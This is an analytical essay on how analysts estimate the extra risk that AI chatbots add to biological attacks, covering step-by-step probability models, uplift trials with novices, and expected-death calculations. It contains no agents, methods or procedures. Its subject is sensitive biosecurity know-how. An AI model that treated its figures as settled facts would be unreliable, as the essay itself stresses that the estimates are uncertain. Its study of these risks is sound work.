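Officials have sometimes moved too quickly from what attackers might do to how soon they will do it. *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* (Suk, Zmorzynska and colleagues, 2011) reports that a US commission on weapons of mass destruction thought terrorists were very likely to use such a weapon by the end of 2013, and more likely a biological one than a nuclear one. No mass-casualty biological attack followed. One forecast can't prove that the commission's reasoning was wrong, but the commission could not have learned how many attackers there were from a more detailed account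 of their skills.

AI could change that number as well as the help each attacker gets. Some people who would never have considered a biological attack might consider one if they believed a chatbot made it feasible, whether or not they were right. A pair of scenarios that both begin with a committed attacker leaves these people out, because they would not have been attackers without AI.

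## Dividing an attack into steps

After choosing an attacker, a scenario writer has to divide the attack into steps. An analyst who multiplies the chances of success at each step may get a different answer if the list of steps changes. The National Academies committee that reviewed the DHS assessment noted that the assessment's ranking of 28 biological agents depended on the assumptions behind each of the model's many steps.

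### How the count changes the answer

Suppose an analyst thinks each step of an attack is fairly hard and gives it a 35% chance of success. The overall chance is 1.5% if the list has four steps, 0.5% if it has five and 0.2% if it has six, although the attack is the same each time. If AI makes every step 28% more likely to succeed, it multiplies the overall chance by 2.7 with four steps, 3.4 with five and 4.4 with six.

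In principle, the number of steps shouldn't matter. An analyst who splits a step with a 35% chance of success into two equal parts should give each part about a 59% chance, because 0.59 × 0.59 is about 0.35, and should split the 28% gain from AI into two gains of about 13%. But specialists who rate steps one at a time may not make this correction unless someone asks them to check that the values for the parts multiply to the value for the whole step. If they don't correct for this, the same attack will look less likely to succeed, and more sensitive to AI, when it is divided into more steps.

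Walsh's totals imply the figures of 35% and 28% if all five steps are equal. The totals don't show how much each step gained, so equal gains are only an assumption for illustration, and someone might accept the gain for only some of the steps. The table shows how Walsh's result changes as fewer steps have a gain.

| Steps at which the chatbot helps | Multiplier | Expected deaths with the chatbot | Added deaths |
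|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 | 1,700 | 1,200 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 1,330 | 830 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1,040 | 540 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 815 | 315 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 640 | 140 |

If the chatbot helps at only two steps, it adds about 315 deaths instead of 1,200. Any two steps give the same result, because a 28% gain in ideation raises the product as much as a 28% gain in production. Anyone who thinks AI matters more at one step therefore has to argue that a larger proportional gain is possible there.

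### Walsh's two lists

Walsh changed the list of steps between the two versions of the paper. The February 2024 version had six, adapted from a chain in Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (2020). *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) summarises that chain as an intention, an idea, biological data such as a genome, a living agent, a period of growth and testing, and release. The June version used the five steps from ideation to deployment.

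In the February table of low, medium and high ratings, Walsh rated the step about biological data highly likely to succeed. The June table replaced that step with acquisition, which Walsh rated unlikely to succeed. A lower rating makes sense because anyone can copy data from a public database, while acquisition in Walsh's sense includes getting the agent, a means of delivery and whatever else the plan needs.

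However, Walsh gave acquisition the same levels of required time, cost, knowledge and resources as the data step had in February. The two steps still got opposite chances of success, which is another sign that the framework lacks a rule for deriving a step's chance of success from its requirements.

The steps where Walsh expects AI to matter most changed accordingly, and in June they were acquisition, production and weaponization. A company that used the table to decide what to test would have had different priorities in February and June. Since the ratings are only Walsh's judgement, the change probably reflects a new way of dividing the attack rather than new evidence about AI.

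Anterola and colleagues divide the attack into ideation, acquisition, enhancement, formulation, delivery and evasion. They have no separate stage for production, which is one of the three steps on Walsh's June list. They do include enhancement, although the novice in their main scenario uses a known agent and might not alter it. If the novice doesn't, an analyst who multiplied in a low chance of success at enhancement would underestimate the attacker's overall chance of success.

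### More steps, stronger attackers

The number of steps also affects which attackers look dangerous. Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* compares the threat from the many people with few resources with the threat from the few groups with a lot. It assumes that an actor's chance of success at each step rises along an S-shaped curve with the actor's power, and that weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. In this model, the likely culprit behind an attack is a powerful actor, but weaker actors can quickly become the more likely culprits as the number of steps falls.

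A simplified version shows why. Suppose 1,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of succeeding at each step, 10 strong actors each have a 90% chance, and all of them try.

| Number of steps | Expected successes, weak actors | Expected successes, strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 5.9 |

The weak actors are the larger threat if the attack has two steps and the smaller one if it has three. Sandberg and Nelson were writing about real obstacles, so a technology that removed one would change the threat. But an analyst who merges two steps, and gives the merged step the same chance of success as the others, will get the same shift even though the attack itself has not changed.

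Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits the attacker most. In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Montague (2023) added a step to their chain, which was to test whether a newly designed agent would spread outside the laboratory. Montague judged this step to be tens of thousands, or even tens of millions, of times harder than the earlier ones, and thought that AI would not make it easier because the obstacle is a lack of real-world data. On this view, only well-resourced groups that mean to do harm could produce a new agent with global consequences, and governments should concentrate on finding their programmes through intelligence work rather than restricting access for large numbers of people.

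Montague presents this as overturning a conclusion that low-powered actors make up most of the danger, but Sandberg and Nelson already identify the powerful actor as the likely culprit in their abstract. The larger problem is that the whole conclusion depends on one added step, which Montague argued was difficult without measuring how difficult. The argument also covers only new agents that can spread widely, so it provides little reassurance about a novice with a known agent.

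### When success at one step predicts success at the next

Multiplying the steps gives the right answer only if each probability is conditional, meaning that it is the chance of completing a step *given that* the attacker has completed all the earlier ones. With a vertical bar for "given", the rule is

$$P = P(s_1) \times P(s_2 \mid s_1) \times P(s_3 \mid s_1, s_2) \times \cdots$$

As Anterola and colleagues point out, multiplying the chance of success at each step, given success at the earlier ones, gives the exact chance of completing them all, even if the steps are not independent. The mistake is to multiply unconditional chances instead. A group that has succeeded at one kind of laboratory work is more likely than the average group to succeed at the next, because it can use many of the same skills.

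Multiplying the average chance of success at each step can greatly underestimate the overall chance. Suppose an attack has five steps. Half of all attackers are skilled and have a 60% chance at each step, while the other half are unskilled and have a 10% chance. Averaged over all attackers, the chance at each step is 35%, and multiplying this across the five steps gives 0.5%. But 86% of the attackers who get through the first step are skilled, so the average chance at the second step is already 53%. The true overall chance, averaged over all attackers, is 3.9%, more than seven times the 0.5% estimate.

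The effect of AI then depends on whom it helps. In each of the last two rows below, a chatbot raises the average step from 35% to 44%, roughly the gain in Walsh's exercise.

| | Skilled, each step | Unskilled, each step | Average step | True overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 60% | 10% | 35% | 3.9% |
| Chatbot helps only the unskilled | 60% | 28% | 44% | 4.0% |
| Chatbot helps only the skilled | 78% | 10% | 44% | 14.4% |

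The risk barely changes when the help goes to people who would still fail at a later step, and almost quadruples when it goes to people who were already fairly likely to succeed. An analyst who multiplied the averages would report that the risk had tripled in both cases. The population is invented, but the example is a reason to distrust any overall multiplier calculated from average scores.

If Walsh's simulation drew scores for the five steps independently, a single run could combine one person's planning score with another's production score. An analyst with the individual results could instead draw one participant per run and multiply that person's five scores, which would preserve any correlation between participants' scores on different steps.

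Dependence between steps can also work against the attacker. Someone who spends nearly all their money on acquisition will have little left for production, and a shortcut at one step may leave a harder problem at the next. In such cases the chance of succeeding at the later step, given success at the earlier one, is lower than the unconditional chance.

Specialists who estimate these probabilities therefore need a carefully worded question. If asked how likely a novice is to manage formulation, they may picture a typical novice, but the calculation requires the probability for the unusual novice who has already completed every earlier step. Anterola and colleagues try to account for skill shared across steps by giving separate probabilities for each level of attacker. This helps, but people within a level still differ. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that experts dispute whether such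 estimates would capture the dependence between steps, and they ignore that dependence in their calculations for cyberattacks.

### Steps with more than one route

A product also assumes that the attacker has to succeed at every item in it. Engineers call this an AND structure. A hospital's emergency power, for example, needs fuel and a working switch and a running generator. If the hospital has two generators and either would be enough, the generators form an OR structure, and the chance that the step succeeds is one minus the chance that every route fails:

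$$p_{\text{step}} = 1 - (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)\cdots$$

If a hospital has two generators that each start 80% of the time, independently of each other, the chance that at least one starts is 96%. An analyst who considered only one generator would underestimate the hospital's safety.

Anterola and colleagues treat acquisition and delivery as OR steps, because an attacker might be able to do each in several ways. If an analyst estimates such a step from only one route, the result will understate the attacker's chance of success.

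Alternative routes could change Walsh's totals considerably. If two of the five equal steps each have a second route that is independent of the first and just as good, the expected toll without a chatbot rises from 500 deaths to about 1,370. That is nearly as large an increase as the chatbot produced when each step had only one route. With a chatbot that improves every route, the toll rises from 1,700 to about 4,120. The chatbot's multiplier falls slightly, from 3.4 to 3.0, because help with one route is worth less to someone who has another. But the number of deaths it adds more than doubles, from 1,200 to about 2,750.

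These figures are close to the most that a second route of equal quality could add, because real routes are rarely independent. A novice who fails at one for lack of skill will probably fail at the other for the same reason, just as both generators will fail if they are filled from the same contaminated tank. An attacker with limited time may also be able to try only one route. A state programme could pursue several at once, so the same step might be an OR step for a state but close to a single obstacle for a lone amateur. Anterola and colleagues write that specialists disagree about how far the routes can replace one another, and that the answer plausibly depends on the attacker.

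### The bottleneck argument

Chatbots most obviously help an attacker by providing information. Peppin and colleagues argued in December 2024 that better access to knowledge might still leave the likelihood of an attack low, because the attacker would also need specialist training, a well-equipped laboratory and the right materials. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access.

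The arithmetic supports them up to a point. A product of probabilities can't be larger than the smallest of them:

$$P \le \min(p_1, p_2, \dots, p_5)$$

If an attacker has a 1% chance of getting through production, then perfect help with everything else can't raise the overall chance above 1%.

This limits the overall chance of success, but not the factor by which AI can raise it. Suppose a chatbot raises the chance of success at ideation from 30% to 90%, and the attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing all the remaining steps. The overall chance rises from 0.03% to 0.09%. It would be accurate to report either that AI tripled the risk or that it added 0.06 percentage points to the chance of success. The bottleneck argument is about the added points. Whether they are few enough to ignore depends on the harm a successful attack would cause. If it would kill 100,000 people, the increase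 amounts to 60 additional expected deaths per attempt.

Trial results so far fit the argument. Novices with language models did much better on computer-based biology tasks in the study by Zhang and colleagues, but no better in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. When Peppin and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no empirical study that connected access to information with the later steps, and they called for analysis of the whole chain. The lack of such studies weakened both claims of danger and reassurances.

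Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had already answered the objection in *The WMDP Benchmark*, defending their test questions, which mainly measure knowledge. They doubted that practical bottlenecks would last, given laboratory automation, outsourcing and the spread of amateur laboratories. They also argued that some knowledge helps people get round practical obstacles. If so, an analyst can't label one step "information" and another "practical" and assume that a chatbot affects only the first.

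### Can practical skill be put into words?

Much of the bottleneck argument depends on tacit knowledge. Sandbrink distinguished several kinds in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023). One is physical, such as the muscle memory for handling a pipette, and an AI assistant may do little to replace it. Another consists of small adjustments that laboratory workers rarely write down but could describe if asked. A third comes from combining several specialisms. An assistant trained to give tailored laboratory advice might lower the barrier for the last two.

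Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in their RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, that safety assessments are wrong to assume that making biological weapons requires tacit knowledge. They propose breaking practical skill into separate abilities, each of which a model could explain in words.

Their main historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian far-right terrorist who built a bomb in 2011 without scientific training, relying heavily on information from the internet. According to the summary in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), they consider his work more complex than the laboratory methods scientists use with animal viruses. They also talked with three AI models from 2024 and concluded that the models gave accurate guidance for a demanding virology task.

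The Breivik case is good evidence that a determined amateur can sometimes learn difficult practical work alone. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens, because amateurs who try and fail seldom become case studies. A complex procedure may also be easier to learn than a simple one if its mistakes are easier to notice. If the internet was enough for Breivik, who had no chatbot, the baseline without AI is higher than many analysts assume, which makes attacks more worrying but leaves less for AI to add.

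An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs objects that arguments of this kind define tacit knowledge too narrowly. Written instructions come from one laboratory, and anyone who follows them elsewhere has to adapt them to different equipment, supplies and expertise. Breivik's notes support both sides. He describes repeated troubleshooting and choices that no instructions had settled, so following a text was not enough. But he did this additional work by himself.

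The conversations with the models show that AI can put a good deal of laboratory guidance into words. They don't show that a beginner could act on it, and the trial by Hong and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that. The trial's implications for better models depend on why the novices failed. If they lacked skill that no advice could have given them, better models will not help much. If they failed because the advice was wrong, as the later review of the transcripts suggests it often was, better models could remove part of the barrier that people had attributed to tacit knowledge.

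### When several steps change together

People who accept the bottleneck argument may still not expect it to hold for long. Anterola and colleagues describe it as a time-limited assumption that needs monitoring. They point to AI agents that guide laboratory workers through smart glasses and robots, and to a research project in which an AI pipeline designed 92 antibody-like molecules against the COVID-19 virus that then passed laboratory tests. None of the work they cite demonstrates a complete attack, and much of it comes from well-equipped research groups, but it suggests that AI is starting to help with practical work as well as reading and planning.

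Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) raises the possibility that AI agents will increasingly coordinate whole biological workflows, from scientific reasoning and experimental planning to laboratory automation. Such agents would help with several steps at once, and the effects would multiply. Doubling the chance of success at each of three hard steps, for example, would raise the overall chance eightfold, compared with twofold for a single step.

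Automation could also turn several steps into one. Walsh's paired scenarios assume that attackers go through the same steps with or without AI, and that assumption would then fail. In Sandberg and Nelson's model, fewer steps favour weaker and more numerous actors, unless getting access to the automated system is itself a hard step. An analyst who kept the original list of steps and adjusted the number for each one separately could miss this change.

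Anterola and colleagues suggest watching for a sustained rise in the estimated chances of success at formulation and delivery. Without a test of delivery, specialists' judgement would have to provide the first sign of a change at that step.

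## Measuring uplift by asking people to act out a scenario

Researchers can recruit people and watch them try some of the earlier steps in a scenario, rather than relying on analysts' judgement for every step. In a human uplift trial, the recruits stand in for the threat actor, a task stands in for all or part of the attack, and a control group without the AI system provides the baseline. Researchers usually assign people to the groups at random, so a large difference in results is probably due to the AI.

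The measured uplift is relative to the tools the control group had, and it applies to people like the recruits doing similar tasks. An analyst who wants to use it in a scenario has to decide whether the scenario's attacker is similar enough to the recruits.

### Planning an attack on paper

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported an early trial with chatbots that RAND began in the summer of 2023. Fifteen teams of three played attackers, and each planned how to achieve one of four harmful outcomes. Every team could use the internet. As Walsh explained in the *Bulletin*, for each outcome one team also had a chatbot and another team had a different chatbot. RAND did not name either chatbot.

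On a nine-point scale of how viable the plans were, teams with one of the two chatbots scored 0.12 points higher than teams with only the internet, and teams with the other scored 0.56 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. The reported p-values imply that a difference would have had to be about one point, perhaps more, to be significant. RAND nevertheless concluded, in a passage that Walsh quoted, that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. The study had only about four teams per chatbot, too few to support such a broad claim. Mouton and colleagues noted that the results were sensitive to who was on each team. They also suggested that planning such an attack may be so difficult that the plans would have been deficient with or without a chatbot.

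A team led by Amazon researchers has since run a much larger trial, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The team had 527 people plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Those in the biology groups had passed at least one relevant college-level course but had not finished a biology degree.

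The instructions gave each recruit a notional scenario, with about a page on the attacker they were to play, including his or her life history, radicalisation and motives. In the biological scenario, the attacker worked alone, had $7,500 and wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. The organisers had already chosen the agent and the target. They decided that this attacker's ideology didn't suit a nuclear plot, so they invented a smuggler with $75,000 for the nuclear scenario.

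On the first day, some recruits planned with an unreleased AI model and the others with an ordinary search engine. On the second day, some of the search-engine group revised their plans with the model's help. Experts then rated the plans without knowing who had used the model. To count as "material", an improvement had to be statistically significant and equal at least a tenth of the rating scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised plans.

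Recruits showed no material uplift in biology, although experts judged that the model gave expert-level instruction in 19% of the biology cases. Good instruction was apparently not enough to make the recruits' plans much better than those written with a search engine.

However, the rule for material uplift is strict because it requires a rise of ten percentage points. For plans made with the model, the lower of the experts' average estimates put the chance of mass casualties at 2.6%. A rise from 0.9% to 2.6% would nearly triple the risk, about the same increase as in Walsh's calculation, but it would be only 1.7 percentage points. The rule is better suited to finding large improvements in an individual step than small changes in the chance of a rare disaster.

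The second-day comparison has a different weakness. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so a better plan on the second day could be due to the extra day's work. Requiring an improvement in both comparisons somewhat reduces the risk of mistaking the effect of extra work for uplift, but it also makes real uplift easier to miss.

### What the control group may use

The same model can appear to help a lot or hardly at all, depending on the baseline. Suppose novices who use a new model answer 45% of a set of biology questions correctly. The other figures in the table are also invented.

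| Tools in the control group | Correct without the new model | Gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those available in 2021 | 10% | 35 points | 4.5 |
| Today's internet, with AI blocked | 15% | 30 points | 3.0 |
| Last year's AI model | 40% | 5 points | 1.1 |

All three rows could be accurate, but they apply to different questions. A government that wants to know how much AI has changed the threat needs a baseline from before capable chatbots existed. A company deciding whether to release another model also needs to know what attackers can already use, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally helpful one is easy to get.

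A baseline that moves with each release can hide a gradual change. If five models in a row each improve novices' results by 10% over the previous model, the total improvement is 61%, yet no single release looks important. Measuring each model against the 2021 tools would show the total improvement, but it would also make every new model look dangerous, even one that helped novices no more than its predecessor did.

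Search engines now show answers written by AI, so an "internet only" control group is harder to define than it used to be. Hong and colleagues blocked these answers in their laboratory trial, and Zhang and colleagues told their control group to use a search tab that leaves them out. Both control groups therefore represent someone searching the web a few years ago. An attacker using a search engine today would get some AI help without opening a chatbot.

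The materials that researchers hand out also become part of the baseline. For one of their eight sets of tasks, Zhang and colleagues gave all the novices the scientific paper on which the tasks were based. The control group scored 0.58 out of 1 and the group with AI scored 0.53, which is effectively no difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI had less to add because the novices didn't have to find the right source themselves. That is plausible, but the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models refused some requests, so the result isn't a clean test of this explanation.

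### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues found large gains on almost everything else. In their study of 57 novices, those with AI did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. Those with AI could use several models from the first half of 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once it came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

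The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers for each wrong one. Accuracy rose roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5% to over 17%. The two measures differ more as people get better at a task. A rise from 50% to 80%, for example, is an odds ratio of 4 but makes people only 1.6 times as accurate. An analyst who used 4.16 instead of 3.5 for each of five steps would overstate the combined effect by more than a factor of two.

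The total of 57 novices also overstates how many people took each test. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered all six sets of written questions, while the other 47, who could program, mostly did one computing task each. The ten alternated between working with and without AI, so an especially able person would have raised the scores for both conditions. This is a sensible design for a small sample, but ten people can't represent every kind of novice.

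On a test of practical virology questions, the novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it. Experts without AI, given 15 to 30 minutes per question, scored 22%. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that by May 2026 the latest models scored between 55% and 61% with no human involved. The novices would often have done better by copying a good model's answer. The gap between the novices' scores with AI and the models' own scores matters for forecasting, because people could close part of it by learning when to trust the model, even if the models never improved.

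Anthropic ran its own trials with novices when evaluating Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models. Zhang and colleagues report that these trials showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, and that this contributed to Anthropic's decision to give Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards. They criticise such trials for testing one model at a time, although an attacker could compare answers from several, and note that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants.

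In a group that small, one person can produce the whole result. If nine people score 20 and the tenth scores 90, the group averages 27, which is 35% higher than a control group where everyone scores 20. Without the tenth person, the uplift disappears. The small trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report* had this problem because it included an outlier. Using an existing model as the baseline for Beam was sensible for a release decision, but it didn't make up for having too few people.

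### Novices in a laboratory

The trial by Hong and colleagues had far more people, and they did physical work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices in Cambridge, Massachusetts, could use an equipped laboratory for four hours each weekday. They worked on five tasks, three of which made up a "core" sequence modelled on virus production, with harmless materials. They knew the goal of each task but received no instructions for reaching it. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

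*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, describes completing the core tasks as the trial's most demanding measure. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them, as did five of the 76 without it. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

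The interval is wide because few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would fail to detect a doubling of the odds about 64% of the time. The result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

Other measures suggest a moderate effect. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group. That 25% relative gain is close to the 28% gain per step implied by Walsh's totals, though the difference between the groups just missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the control group.

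After seeing the data, the researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Multiplying 1.42 across the steps of an attack would be a mistake, because the effect varied from task to task and success at one task wasn't independent of success at the others. Over three tasks, multiplying would give $1.42^3 \approx 2.9$, but the same model's estimate for the three core tasks together was 1.32.

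The trial also tested the kind of forecasts that scenario writers get from experts. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecast was that 12% of the control group and 27% of the group with AI would complete the core tasks, or about 9 and 21 people. The actual numbers were 5 and 4.

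The forecasters clearly overestimated how many people with AI would succeed. They may have been less wrong about the multiplier, since their ratio of 2.25 is inside the trial's confidence interval. But an analyst who used the forecast of 27% would have put the attacker's chance of completing these tasks at five times the rate observed in the trial.

### Why the two results differ

Both trials used models from around mid-2025, so better models can't explain why novices gained so much at a computer and so little in the laboratory. Part of the explanation is that novices in the computer study started from a very low level. Even with AI, they got more than four in five answers wrong. If a laboratory procedure depended on three decisions and a novice had a 28% chance of getting each one right, only about 2% of novices would get all three. Test questions are deliberately hard, so these numbers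 don't apply directly to laboratory work, but a large improvement in answers can still lead to very few finished experiments.

The questions also differ, because experts write the test questions and include the right technical terms and relevant facts. A novice at a laboratory bench has to notice that something is wrong, work out what to ask and then judge the reply. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". An expert might have spotted the errors.

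Rodriguez and colleagues tried to separate the effects of bad advice from those of poor manual skills. In one core task, people had to choose materials and a method before starting the practical work. The trial had counted 56 people in the AI group as asking for the right materials, but only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed, which made the practical work look like the main obstacle.

But many of the 56 had asked for several materials, both right and wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that only 29 people had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%. This is probably an upper limit for the whole group, since people who choose correctly may also be better with their hands. Still, much of the failure that looked like a lack of practical skill happened when people chose their materials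 and method, which depended only on information.

A model that chose correctly would have let up to twice as many people attempt practical work that could succeed. Only another trial could show how many of them would finish that work.

People may also learn some practical skills faster than analysts have assumed. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult without a teacher, but more than half of the control group learned to do it. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) estimates that people need days to learn basic manual techniques with supervision, weeks to learn them without it, and years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. These estimates are based on the experience of scientists at one organisation, not on measurements, but they fit the trial fairly well. In its 156 hours, many people learned one technique but very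 few completed a longer sequence. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a movement than to follow a description of one.

### How recruits differ from attackers

None of the recruits wanted to hurt anyone, and a real attacker would try harder. That effort would improve the attacker's results both with and without AI. Uplift is the difference between the two, so the recruits' weaker motivation does not necessarily mean that trials understate the danger.

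The laboratory trial offers a rough check on whether determined people benefit more from AI. Of the 153 recruits, 25 dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures. Among the 128 who kept coming, 80% of those with AI and 63% of those without it succeeded in growing cells, compared with 69% and 55% of all recruits. The people who kept coming did better in both groups, but the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it hardly changed, from 1.25 for all recruits to 1.28. Attendance at a paid study is a poor proxy for an attacker's determination, but these results give no sign that determined people benefit much more from AI.

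A trial can understate or overstate AI's effect depending on its length. Suppose a novice needs ten weeks to finish a task with the internet and seven weeks with AI. In a six-week trial nobody finishes, so AI appears useless. In an eight-week trial only the people with AI finish, so it appears decisive. An attacker who has six months will finish either way, and AI will have saved three weeks. In the laboratory trial, people with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. If the trial had run longer, they might have turned their lead at the intermediate steps into more completed tasks, or the control group might have caught up.

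Recruits also can't choose their own method. In the trial by Gupta and colleagues, everyone had the same agent, target and budget. This made the plans easy to compare, but the trial couldn't measure any help AI might give in choosing these. As in Walsh's paired scenarios, this could hide an effect of AI in either direction.

The laboratory trial was easier than an attack in several ways, because recruits didn't have to find or equip a laboratory, obtain anything, or carry out the separate tasks as one project. It was also harder in some ways, because they couldn't ask another person for help, work in a group or study outside their sessions. Each of these conditions affects the chance of success both with and without AI, and there is no general rule for which it affects more. For example, a colleague who knows biology could make a chatbot unnecessary, or could make it far more useful by catching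 its mistakes.

Recruits had no reason to fear arrest either. Someone planning a crime may be afraid to ask a colleague a revealing question, and so could value a chatbot more. Another attacker might avoid chatbots for fear that the company keeps records. Gupta and colleagues asked specialists in terrorism and law enforcement to estimate the chance that the authorities would stop each plot. This is a reasonable way to include the risk of arrest, but it makes part of the trial's result an expert judgement about an imaginary attacker, as in a notional scenario.

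Critics could also object that the laboratory recruits used AI badly. They had four hours of training, and 40% of those with AI never showed a model a picture of their work. Yet the people who used AI more, or uploaded more pictures, were not clearly more successful at growing cells. That comparison could hide a benefit, because people who are struggling may ask for help more often. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a commentary by Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors. Righetti thinks trials might underestimate what a model could do for someone who had learned to use it well, and adds that nobody yet knows whether trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world.

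A larger sample would narrow the confidence interval but would not remove any of these differences. It would help with the separate problem that trials report averages, while a government may worry most about the rare person with unusual ability. If AI made a decisive difference to one novice in a thousand, a trial with 77 people in the AI group would probably include no such person.

The trials also provide little evidence about experts. As Righetti points out, the laboratory trial tested only whether AI lets novices do work they otherwise couldn't. Testing whether it helps a team of specialists design something new would be much harder, because specialists are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define. An analyst can't use results from undergraduates to estimate how much AI would help a state laboratory.

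### Trials and release dates

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, and four people spent more than a year on it. METR counted four new frontier models released while it was running. Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year, each covering several models, and using quick written tests in between. The trials would then show how far the written tests can be trusted.

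This plan assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result. But Reflection released its model Beam with open weights, so people can download it and run it on their own computers. If a large trial found a problem six months later, Reflection could not recall those copies.

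## From chance of success to expected deaths

Trials measure how well people perform a task, but an official deciding whether to restrict an AI model will usually want to know how many lives are at stake. Expected deaths per year can be calculated by multiplying the chance of success by the number of attempts per year and the number of deaths per successful attack. Anterola and colleagues could not calculate this figure for biological attacks.

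A notional scenario usually assumes both the attempt rate and the death toll. Both of Walsh's scenarios begin with someone who has already decided to attack, and every success kills 100,000 people, so only the chance of success came from data. If either the attempt rate or the toll is ten times too high, the estimate of expected deaths will be ten times too high, however good the trial was.

### Righetti's lone-actor epidemic

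*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) tries to estimate all three terms. In its scenario, written for the research institute GovAI, one person or a group of up to five makes and releases a virus without direction from a terrorist organisation or a state. An outbreak counts as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Righetti chose epidemics because they could kill more people than most other attacks. He chose lone actors partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to help. Selecting lone actors for this reason makes the result a poor guide to how much AI helps attackers in general.

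The model multiplies six quantities: the number of people with a given education and enough money, the share who could make the virus in a laboratory, the share of those who would also overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory, the rate at which people try, the chance that a release starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths that follow. The table shows Righetti's central values for three of them. STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

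| Group | People | Could make the virus, without AI → with AI | Attempts per million people a year, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with doctorates | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| STEM graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Two test results define the "with AI" case. In a randomised trial, the share of STEM graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza would have to be ten percentage points higher with AI than without it. A panel of security specialists would also have to rate attack plans that graduates wrote with AI at an average of 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet scored about half that in the RAND study by Mouton and colleagues.

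If AI passed both tests and nobody added safeguards, Righetti estimates that the number of people able to carry out such an attack would rise from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of a lone-actor epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

### Where the sevenfold rise comes from

Righetti's model applies the attempt rates only to people who could succeed. If people who would fail make attempts at the same rates, the table implies about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide without AI and 5.2 with it. The chance that an attempt ends in a release then follows from the yearly chance of an epidemic and the 20% chance that a release starts one.

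| | Without AI | With AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 2.6 | 5.2 | 2 |
| Chance that an attempt ends in a release | 0.3% | 1.0% | 3.5 |
| Chance that a release starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.05% | 7 |

The multiplier of 3.5 is close to Walsh's 3.4 only by coincidence, since the two analyses use different attackers, steps and data. The doubling of attempts has no counterpart in Walsh's scenarios. Righetti reasons that more people might try if they knew AI had greatly improved their chances. That is plausible, but no trial measured it. Three of the eleven people who reviewed the model thought raising the attempt rate was too speculative.

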